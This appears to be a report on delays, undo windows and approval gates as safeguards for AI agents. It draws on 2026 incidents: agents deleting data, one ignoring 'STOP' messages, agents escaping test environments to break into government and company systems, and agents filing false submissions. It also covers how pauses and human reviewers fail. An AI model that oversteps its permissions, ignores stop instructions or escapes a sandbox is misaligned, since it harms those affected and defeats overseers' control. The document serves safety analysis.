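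Sources disagree about whether an agent did it. TV4 first described a technical fault. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent was responsible, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* suggests that her statements leave some room for AI involvement. Later the same day, TV4 said its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, not AI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 and Mastiff have reputations to protect, and Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, so it's hard to know whom to believe.

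Both sides agree that the edit disappeared, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the backup system failed. A working soft delete would have kept the season, whoever deleted it, as long as someone noticed the loss before the undo window closed. Nobody has said publicly how long it took anyone to notice. The value of a hold is harder to assess, because it would depend on which action removed the files and whether anyone at Mastiff would have seen the request.

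### Noticing without being able to stop it

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, watched the AI agent OpenClaw delete her email and couldn't stop it from her phone. She ran the agent on a Mac mini and controlled it by text message. Krebs on Security (2026) and Willison (2026) describe the case from her posts and screenshots.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for new text. Her instruction to wait got lost in the process, and the agent began moving emails to the trash in bulk.

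At 6:00 pm the Meta AI director asked what was going on. At 6:01 she told the agent not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept going until she ran to the computer and killed all the processes, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026).

The approval gate Yue thought she had was only a sentence in the agent's context. Nothing outside the model blocked deletions until she agreed, so once that sentence disappeared, nothing required her approval. Her messages telling the agent to stop had the same weakness, because they also depended on the agent to comply.

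A ten-minute hold could have saved every email the agent had tried to delete since 5:50, if Yue could have cancelled the pending deletions from her phone. The queue and its cancel button would have to run in software separate from the agent. If cancelling had required the agent to withdraw its own requests, the hold would not have helped, because the agent was ignoring her messages.

An undo window probably existed anyway. One of the commands in her screenshot put messages in the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she could have restored them if the agent didn't also empty the trash. She would still have had to run to the computer, because every extra minute meant more messages to restore.

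### Messages and payments that nobody can take back

If the same agent had sent 200 emails instead of deleting them, the trash folder would not have helped. Exact restoration requires keeping the old copy and being able to put it back without anyone else's help. The host of a deleted database can do that, but once a message or payment has gone out, the sender depends on what other people do with it.

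Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, created an agent called Lobstar Wilde to trade cryptocurrency and gave it its own wallet. On 22 February 2026, a stranger on X asked it for 4 SOL, a small amount of cryptocurrency. The agent instead sent him about 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens, worth roughly $442,000, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). Whale Alert cites observers who suspect a decimal or interface error. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, puts the value nearer $250,000 and says the agent sent 1,000 times what it intended.

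The agent made the payment because the stranger asked for it, but the amount seems to have been a mistake. According to ForkLog (2026), the agent soon posted that it had meant to send four dollars and had "accidentally sent him my entire holdings". Noticing the error so soon didn't help, because the transfer was final and only the recipient could send the tokens back. He sold some of them for about $40,000.

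A hold would have had a good chance of stopping this transfer. A reviewer wouldn't need to understand cryptocurrency to see that a small gift shouldn't empty the wallet, and the stranger could have waited an hour for his money. But the hold would need to be in the wallet's software, outside the agent's control. Chloe (2026), writing for the cryptocurrency site ChainCatcher, similarly argues for a safeguard between an agent's reasoning and the wallet that carries out its decisions. Someone would also need to review the transfer before the hold ended. If Pash had been asleep, only an approval gate would have kept the tokens in the wallet.

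Mistaken messages can also do harm. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted invented information about an unsolved murder to a US police website during test tasks, according to Observator News, which cites an Anthropic report. The Insider reports that Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete, false visa applications through the US State Department's website.

Anthropic can tell the police to disregard the murder tip, but it can't give back time officers have already spent on it. Holding the agents' submissions to outside websites for review could have stopped both the tip and the visa applications. A reviewer would probably have recognised them easily, since a test has no reason to contact the police or apply for a visa. Even a day's wait would have done little harm, because the agents were running tests. A rate limit of one submission an hour would have slowed the visa applications but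 let the murder tip through.

Public posts fall in between. If an agent publishes a company's unreleased prices, someone can take the page down before more people read or copy it.

| What the agent did | What reversing it requires | What an undo window can do | What a hold can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted a database | The host still has the old copy | Bring the data back, though the service is down until then | Prevent both the loss and the outage |
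| Sent a message that someone has read | The reader would have to forget it | Nothing, beyond leaving time for a correction | Keep the message from going out |
| Published a page | Every reader and copier would have to forget or delete it | Limit how many more people see it | Keep the page from appearing |
| Made a final transfer | The recipient agrees to return the money | Nothing | Keep the money in the account |

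An undo window for deletions can run for days without slowing anyone's work much, because the deletion appears to happen at once. A hold on messages makes every recipient wait, even when the message is fine. A company will therefore accept a 48-hour window for restoring a database more readily than a 48-hour hold on every email, so mistakes it can't reverse, such as sending the wrong message, will often get the shorter delay.

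### What incident reports leave out

Deletions that someone catches in time rarely make the news. *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), posted on Railway's forum in May, reported that Railway's own AI agent had erased a live database. Railway's bot checked the screenshots and found that the agent had only prepared the deletion and that the changes had then been discarded, so the data should still have been there. Railway's system holds such changes until someone clicks "Deploy", which makes the safeguard an approval gate, not a timed delay. The story went no further than the forum.

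First reports can also get the cause wrong. Earlier the same month, siriuswitje (2026), in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, blamed Railway's agent for a missing database. After about a week, Railway confirmed that the data was still on the volume and that an outage had damaged the database's internal log. An incident count based on the first post would have wrongly included this as a deletion.

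The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 by deciding to "delete and recreate the environment". PC Gamer's *'The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention'* reports that Amazon instead blamed an employee's access settings and said the interruption affected one service in one region. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems. An undo window might have let Amazon restore the environment sooner, but customers would still have lost service in the meantime.

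People probably also noticed the harm sooner in published cases than they do on average. A missing database stops a business within minutes, and its owner has good reason to complain in public. If an agent deletes an old archive, nobody may notice until someone needs the files a year later, if anyone ever does. The Railway customer who wrote after the 48 hours had passed may be more typical than Crane of people whose losses don't disrupt their work right away.

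Because of these biases, published incidents can't be used to calculate a success rate for delays. Ten published deletions that had no delay don't show how many a delay would have caught, and a hundred cases in which a delay prevented the loss would leave almost no public record. Hosting companies could help answer this by counting how many deletions go through their undo windows, how many of those customers reverse, and how many were made by agents. Railway presumably knows how often customers use its restoration links, but no such figures appear to be public.

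## Incidents and measurements of harm that builds up slowly

Enforced delays can miss slow harm, even though there is plenty of time to step in. Each action can pass through its own hold without looking wrong, as with the wrongly filed invoices described earlier, and the total harm becomes visible only later.

### Accumulation, persistence and continued access

Slow harm can take three forms, and delays work differently against each.

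Accumulation means that many small errors add up. Suppose an agent gets five invoices wrong a day and someone notices after 60 days. If each invoice has a 48-hour undo window, the company can reverse only about 10 of the 300 wrong invoices. A 30-day window would cover half of them.

Persistence means that one unnoticed change keeps doing damage. If an agent enters the wrong tax rate in the invoicing software, every later invoice is wrong, even though the agent never touches them. A hold is more likely to work here than against accumulation because the reviewer needs to catch only one action. But if the reviewer misses it, holding the agent's later actions won't help, because the damage comes from the invoicing software. An instruction planted in an agent's memory can do lasting damage in a similar way.

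Continued access means that someone keeps the ability to do harm, for example because an agent copied a password or let an outside account read private files. The owner can end the access at any time by changing the password or removing the permission, but doing so doesn't undo any disclosure.

### Three incidents and their dates

In each of three incidents from 2026, a developer's agents got into other organisations' systems during training or testing. The incidents have unusually precise dates, which show how long it took people to notice. They can't show whether an enforced delay would have worked, because none was involved.

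The first involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The agent had trouble finding the figures and got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, dates this to the early morning of 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States).

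Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models broke into three real organisations in separate incidents. The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional companies and had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment.

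In the third case, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Antena 3's *Modelele AI „evadate” ale OpenAI au petrecut 4 zile pe internet*, a Romanian article based on Politico's reporting, reports 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The attack on Hugging Face itself lasted from 11 to 13 July.

| | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests | Hugging Face |
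|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 18 June (US date) | April, for the earliest breaches | 9–13 July |
| Developer identified its agent's role | By 12 August | 24 July | 20 July |
| Developer told those affected | 10 September | 27 July | About ten days after the attack |
| Public disclosure | 24 September | 30 July | 15 or 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Time from first action to identification | Up to 55 days | At least 85 days for the earliest | 11 days |
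| Number of 48-hour windows in that time | About 27 | At least 42 | Between 5 and 6 |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI traced it. Hugging Face published its first account on 15 July, according to Antena 3, or 16 July, according to other reports, when it still didn't know whose agents were responsible. The ten-day figure comes from *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026).

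A 48-hour undo window, like the one Railway uses for deleted volumes, would have closed long before the developers identified any of these incidents. A longer window wouldn't have recovered the information either, because most of the harm was disclosure.

A harm can also happen quickly and be discovered late. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent kept its access to the Medicare portal, so most of the harm there may have been complete by the end of the morning. But the security flaw remained open to anyone else who found it until the agency took the portal offline 88 days later, on 15 September. Any login details the agent copied would also have worked until someone changed them.

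The first account of the damage also seems to have been incomplete. Information Age reports that OpenAI said in its September email to the agency that it had found no evidence the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

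### What a reviewer would have seen

Reviewing each action separately would probably not have revealed all of these problems. OpenAI's review found that its agents had also used the websites of three other Australian agencies in questionable ways. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the model used a public mapping tool that supplied the credentials for its own data requests. The system also returned logs and configuration details. At the Victorian health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI says it's unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's policies.

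A reviewer who checked one of these requests during a hold would have seen an agent, assigned to find public statistics, requesting statistics from a public website. Even with months of hindsight, OpenAI couldn't say whether some of the access was allowed, so a longer hold alone probably wouldn't have settled the matter.

At Hugging Face, the number of actions would have been a problem too. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that investigators described thousands of small decisions made one after another, with the agents trying something else whenever a route failed. The agents took 17,600 actions in a little over four days, or about three a minute. With a ten-minute hold on each, about 30 would have been waiting at any moment. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would have needed about 49 hours to check them all. Many of those actions were presumably more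 obviously wrong than a request for crime statistics, so the reviewer might not have needed to see many of them, but the delay would have helped only if someone was reviewing the actions.

There were earlier signs as well. OpenAI's technical report on the attack describes agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May, then causing an outage of an internal software store in early July. Either event could have prompted a review of the agents' activity as a whole, which is different from checking whether the next action is acceptable.

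### How the developers found out

The attack on Hugging Face led to the discovery of the Medicare and Anthropic incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the attack. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. OpenAI found the Medicare access in a similar search through its earlier runs.

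The notice times therefore depend on when an unrelated attack happened. If OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in October, both developers might well have taken three months longer to find the earlier incidents. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that agents had broken into, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic had to look through 141,006 runs, of which six involved a breach. A reviewer who read a random 1% of them, about 1,400 transcripts, would have had a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Searching for signs of internet access was far more effective, because the models weren't supposed to have it. In one of the breaches, a model scanned about 9,000 outside targets, and an alarm triggered by the first outside connection would have caught it almost at once. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped surface the problem sooner.

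Both developers also say that the safeguards on their public products would have detected or blocked this behaviour. They had switched some of these safeguards off for the tests, which were meant to measure what the models could do without them. The claims are plausible, but they are hypothetical and come from the companies themselves.

Both companies had also kept the logs that a late review needs, although logs can't reverse anything. If they had deleted transcripts after 30 days, as a smaller company might to save storage, they would probably have found neither the Medicare access nor the April breaches.

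### From a warning to a response

The Medicare case shows that a problem can go unreported for weeks after it is noticed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the email came 84 days after the first access. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI later apologised for its handling of the incident.

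Part of the reason was that OpenAI hadn't decided what it should do. OpenAI and Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that notifying the authorities was at their own discretion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company was still trying to develop a standard. He also said that chief executive Sam Altman didn't know about the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September, although other people at the company did.

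The agency then took several days to act on the email:

| Australian time | Event | Hours since the email |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tip-offs from the public | 0 |
| Friday 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff see the email in a daily check | 35.5 |
| Monday 14 September | Staff begin to check whether the flaw is real | At least 93 |
| Tuesday 15 September, 6 pm | The agency takes the portal offline | About 135 |

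If a 48-hour undo window had opened when the email arrived, the staff would have first seen the warning on Friday afternoon, with 12.5 hours left before the window closed before dawn on Saturday. They had a written description of the problem from the company responsible. Someone who only suspects that an agent's records are wrong would probably need longer.

The agency had understandable reasons to wait. The inbox attracts hoaxes, as Tom's Hardware notes, and the agency had to weigh the effect of closing a public service. It also rated the incident as low impact. Slow harm may often get this treatment because it doesn't look like an emergency on any given day.

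### Documents that get worse over long editing

The incidents show how long people can take to notice a problem, but not how damage grows. The best measurements of that growth come from an experiment on editing documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on 310 sets of work materials from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography.

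The experiment relies on edits that can be reversed. In one example, a model receives the accounts of a non-profit and must split them into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, the model must then merge the files back into one list in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result should match the original. The software repeats this with different pairs of edits until the model has made 20 edits, ten forwards and ten back.

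After each pair, a program compares the document with the original. It has separate rules for each field, so a recipe with 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g loses no points, but one with 800 g loses some. A score of 100 means nothing is missing or wrong. The last column below shows how many runs had at least one large failure, which Laban and colleagues define as a pair of edits that lowered the score by ten points or more.

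| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

Although the averages fell steadily, most individual documents came through some edits almost unharmed and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single pair of edits. These large failures account for about 80% of the total damage.

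Most of the damage comes from a few bad edits, so a reviewer who used a hold to compare each new version with the last might prevent much of it. If the damage came from hundreds of tiny errors, the reviewer would have little chance of catching it at any one step. The decline is closer to a series of fast harms that nobody noticed at the time.

Nobody reviewed the edits in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice the bad ones. The program could find the damage only after the second edit of each pair, when the document was supposed to match the original again. After the first edit, the accounts are meant to look different, so a missing payment might have moved to another file. A real user who asks for the split may never ask for the merge, and so would have no merged version to compare with the original.

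Weaker models mostly lost content, which a simple count of items could reveal, while the strongest models mostly kept the content but got it wrong. A count would miss, for example, a €200 payment recorded as €800 with a plausible date and description.

A model reviewer might not solve this. Laban and colleagues compared documents using general methods, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, and the results explained at most 25% of the variation in the specialised scores. This is a reason to be cautious about asking a model whether the new version "looks the same", although it doesn't measure how often a model would catch a bad edit during a hold.

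Checking an agent's first few edits and then trusting it could also be misleading. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20. When the experiment continued to 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell below 60, although the damage grew more slowly than at first. Scores were also lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000.

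The results don't apply to all work, since 17 of the 19 models did almost no damage when working in Python. Newer models will probably do better, since the score for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. Giving models tools for reading and writing files didn't help in this experiment, but the tools were basic, and a well-designed agent might do better.

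These tests also can't show how long errors last in real use. The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues showed that people miss many defects in agent-written code, but it didn't measure how long those defects would take to find later. If a billing program ignores refunds, the error might go unnoticed until a customer who is owed one complains, which could take a day in a busy shop or a year in a quiet one. The time people took to notice the incidents can't fill this gap, because those incidents were break-ins.

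### When every good copy has expired

An undo window for slow harm has to start before the first error. Suppose a company backs up its customer records every day and keeps each backup for 30 days. An agent starts getting addresses wrong on 1 March, and someone notices on 10 April. The oldest backup is then from 11 March and contains ten days of errors, so the company has no clean backup to restore.

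The document experiment gives a rough idea of how often this could happen. Suppose a user keeps only the ten most recent versions of a file and checks for problems after 20 edits. In 42.5% of GPT 5.4's runs, the first large failure had happened by the tenth edit, so every version the user kept would contain the damage. Those runs were about three-quarters of the ones that had a large failure. The figure would be lower for a user who checked more often, and the experiment didn't include backups. Still, it shows why keeping only the last few versions is weak protection over a long task.

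Keeping backups for longer solves only part of the problem. A company may have to choose between a recent copy that contains the errors and an old one that lacks months of good work, like the backup PocketOS first restored. Keeping daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year could make it more likely to have a clean copy without using much more storage. The company would still need to work out which later changes to keep.

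A record of the agent's changes would help more. The company could check those addresses and correct only the wrong ones. This would work even after the undo window had closed, as long as an old order still had the correct address or the customer could supply it.

Backup copies are less important when the harm comes from one persistent change. Someone who finds a wrong tax rate in invoicing software can correct it in seconds, even a year later. Fixing the invoices sent in the meantime is harder, and restoring a backup of the software won't correct them.

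### Spending caps and alarms on totals

Slow harm is much easier to contain when something keeps a running total of it. Spending is the simplest case. If an agent gets stuck in a loop on Friday at 6 pm and calls a paid service 20 times a minute, at five cents a call, the bill reaches $3,780 by Monday at 9 am. A reviewer who looks at one call sees only a five-cent charge and lets it through.

| Safeguard | Cost by Monday at 9 am |
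|---|---|
| A one-minute hold on each call, with no objection | About $3,780 |
| A cap of $200 a day that resets at midnight | $800 |
| A cap of $200 in total | $200 |
| An alarm at $100, with someone who stops the agent an hour later | $160 |
| The same alarm, based on billing data that is eight hours old | $640 |

The figures are invented, and a real bill with times for the alarm and the shutdown would be better evidence. But the table shows what each safeguard depends on. A total cap works even if nobody is awake, but it also stops the agent when the spending is legitimate. The alarm lets a person decide, but it works only if the spending data is up to date and someone responds. A daily cap, like other rate limits, only slows the loss, so without an alarm the bill keeps growing.

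The same method works for anything that software can count, such as emails sent, files deleted or outside addresses contacted. A mail assistant that normally sends 30 messages a day could stop and alert its owner at 100, even if each message looks fine to a reviewer.

In one of the breaches in Anthropic's tests, an automatic check limited a continuing harm, though it didn't track a running total. A model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already downloaded and run it. Without the removal, more systems would presumably have done so, since Anthropic didn't discover the incident until its review in July.

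Even in this case, the check came too late to prevent some of the harm. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Removing the package stopped new downloads but didn't cancel the stolen credentials.

Totals can also miss errors. If an agent pays the right amount to the wrong suppliers, the company's total spending looks normal. In the accounts from the document experiment, adding up the payments before and after each edit would catch a changed amount but not a payment filed under the wrong type of expense. A long report or a piece of music may have no simple number that changes when the content gets worse, so someone would have to compare a sample with the originals.

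Holding a single record for longer would not reveal a rise in the error rate. The company has to check a sample of records large enough to show the pattern. If 1% of its records were wrong before it used an agent and 3% are wrong now, a check of 100 records from each period would find about one error before and three after, which could easily be chance. A check of 500 from each would find about five and 15, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

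Slow harms therefore suit delays only in part. They leave time to react, but that time helps only if someone searches for the right thing. Anthropic had months to notice the April breaches and found them within two days of starting to look.

If records are checked regularly, an undo window should last at least as long as the interval between checks plus the time needed to investigate an error. If a company compares its records once a week and needs five days to investigate a discrepancy, an error made just after one check may take 12 days to resolve. A 48-hour window would close before then, while a 30-day window would leave time for a missed check. The 12-day figure assumes that the first check after the error catches it. If errors become visible only after they have accumulated for two months, the window has to cover those two months as well.

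## How pauses work and are used in deployed agent systems

A delay can help only if the software waits and someone uses that time. Tests of the software developers use to build pauses show whether agents actually stop, and company records show what people do when they can step in.

### Actions that go ahead during a pause

Many developers build agents on a framework, a ready-made library that handles tool calls, pauses and cancellations. *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint from July 2026 by an independent researcher, tested six of them: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The main tests used small scripted programs instead of language models, so the results depend only on the framework. Each program recorded exactly when an action took effect.

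CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run. The other five can pause for approval beforehand, but all had the fault described earlier, in which one action waits while another from the same step goes ahead. For example, if only a refund needs approval, the email telling the customer about it goes out before the reviewer can reject the refund.

The tests also found three other faults:

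| Fault | Example | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| An action beside the pause goes ahead | The email goes out while the refund waits | All five frameworks that offer approval beforehand |
| An action before the pause happens twice | The agent charges a card, waits for approval, then charges the card again when it resumes | Both versions of LangGraph |
| An action takes effect after a cancellation | The user cancels the run, but the message still goes out | All six frameworks, at least for some kinds of tool |
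| An action takes effect after a timeout | The software reports that time has run out, and then the payment goes through | Both versions of LangGraph, and Microsoft Agent Framework |

These faults are avoidable. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, doesn't allow its timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, and three of the frameworks record finished work and don't repeat it.

A faster reviewer couldn't have stopped the action that ran alongside the paused one, because it took effect before the framework was ready to receive a decision. In tests with pauses from zero to two seconds, the length made no difference. Holding the refund for ten hours instead of ten seconds still wouldn't stop the email.

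In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that ran alongside a gate took effect during the pause, but none of the 363 that came after it did. A developer who adds one gate and assumes it stops the whole agent may therefore let other actions through. A separate hold directly before every consequential action should prevent this.

### How often agents run into the fault

The preprint also tested four real models in LangGraph, running each on three tasks 100 times per task. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3 70B, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for the DeepSeek model. Whenever a model requested the actions together, LangGraph executed one of them during the pause.

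These rates probably overstate how often the fault occurs in everyday work, because models were known to request several actions at once on the three tasks. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, two models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. They requested a consequential action in 71 cases, never with a harmless lookup alongside it. But GPT-4o requested two changes together in nine of its 52 cases. On jobs that naturally involve two separate actions, such as releasing software and telling the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. How often the fault occurs therefore depends on the kind of work. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are also old, and newer models may behave differently.

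User reports don't show how often one action goes ahead while the user is deciding about another. The preprint collected 13 public bug reports of related failures, such as a cancelled task that ran to completion, but none described this one. Either it seldom happens, or users blame something else when they find that an email they thought they had stopped was sent.

The proposed repair is SoundGate, a separate program that must approve every tool action before it happens. When the 1,200 runs went through SoundGate, no action took effect during a pause. In 20 benchmark tasks, it allowed all 20 legitimate changes and typically added about a millisecond to each.

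SoundGate covers only the tools that a developer connects to it. A tool that someone forgets to connect acts without waiting, as Railway's API did. In the preprint's design, the operating system prevents this by blocking every network connection except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error on first use, which is annoying but much safer than letting it skip the delay unnoticed.

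### What happens when nobody answers

SoundGate can end a wait after a set time by rejecting the action. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* similarly advises developers that if a reviewer doesn't respond in time, the system should pass the request to someone else or fall back on a safe option, normally blocking the action. Both designs are therefore approval gates with a deadline rather than enforced delays.

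Blocking is the safer choice for a large payment, but AWS warns that an agent can stall indefinitely if there is no deadline or backup reviewer. It also warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". As a baseline, AWS suggests letting agents read freely, sending low-risk changes to one reviewer, and applying stricter approval to financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. A company could use the same tiers to decide which actions to delay.

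### How people supervise agents in practice

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents and separate data from Claude Code. In the table below, a turn is the time from when Claude Code starts work until it stops, whether it has finished, asked a question or been interrupted.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Customers' tool calls that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |
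| Customers' tool calls with some human involvement | 73% |
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% for newer users, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupted | 5% for new users, about 9% for more experienced ones |

At the 0.8% rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would make about eight irreversible ones, few enough to hold each one for a person to review properly. Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels class about a fifth of tools as irreversible, but agents presumably use the others far more often.

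The average combines very different uses, though. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and a long coding task with hundreds of small edits adds many more calls to the average than a short task that sends one email. For an agent that answers customers' messages, most of the important actions could be irreversible. A system would also have to identify the eight calls before they ran.

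Claude classified which calls were irreversible and which had a human involved. Privacy rules kept Anthropic from inspecting the data by hand, but it checked the method against internal data where it could. In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript might contain a customer's message only because the agent was moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. Claude also couldn't reliably tell real actions from tests.

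Even if the 73% is right, people may have reviewed fewer than 73% of actions before they took effect. On the simplest tasks, 87% of calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

### Why interruptions don't show how many errors people miss

Suppose two people each supervise 100 turns and interrupt nine of them to stop a mistake. Both have an interruption rate of 9%, but if one person's agent made ten mistakes and the other's made 30, the first person caught 90% of the mistakes and the second caught 30%. Measuring that difference requires counting the mistakes that nobody interrupted, and Anthropic's study doesn't include that count.

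Users often interrupt for reasons other than mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help. Claude also classified these reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder work. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users, and they may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. The figures therefore don't show that the same person would change this way with practice.

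Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period. Better work by the agent probably explains at least part of the drop, but staff would also intervene less if they had stopped watching the agent.

### How often people approve what an agent asks

At the time of that study, Claude Code asked by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting 97%. The two counts may cover different users and periods, so the difference isn't necessarily a trend.

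If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of every 100, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test how carefully people review requests, researchers have to include some that should be refused.

Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

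The testers did much worse than the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, who knew that their job was to judge requests. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful. Habitual approval could explain the decline over a session, although people who received 50 requests may have differed from the others in some other way.

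Smaller studies describe the same habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants reported reading permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

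Some users remove the pause. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who skipped these requests and then lost files. They had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

If someone habitually clicks "approve" on every request within two seconds, the approval gate works like a two-second enforced delay. A ten-minute hold instead would free that person from clicking, but nothing in these results suggests that they would use the time to read the command. Reducing the number of requests might help more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, cut requests by 84%.

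Anthropic has since moved most of the checking from people to a model. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, the agent waits while a model reviews actions that could do damage and blocks those that look dangerous. In the test with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

Anthropic is arguing for its own product here, and its earlier results were less favourable. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic says that in these misses the check usually detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes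 systems, and a hold could give the reviewer time to ask what the user meant.

### Whether a safety net makes people less careful

People may check an action less carefully if they know they can undo it. That could be sensible, since there's little point in spending five minutes checking a change that takes five seconds to reverse. But less checking can also make an undo window less valuable than it looks.

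Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and a careful reviewer catches 50 before they take effect. The company then adds an undo window. The reviewer relaxes and catches only 30, but someone later reverses 60% of the other 70, so 28 mistakes do lasting harm instead of 50. Now suppose the window covers only some of the actions people think it covers. If it covered none, all 70 mistakes would do lasting harm. With these invented numbers, the window makes the company worse off if it covers less than about 48% of those actions.

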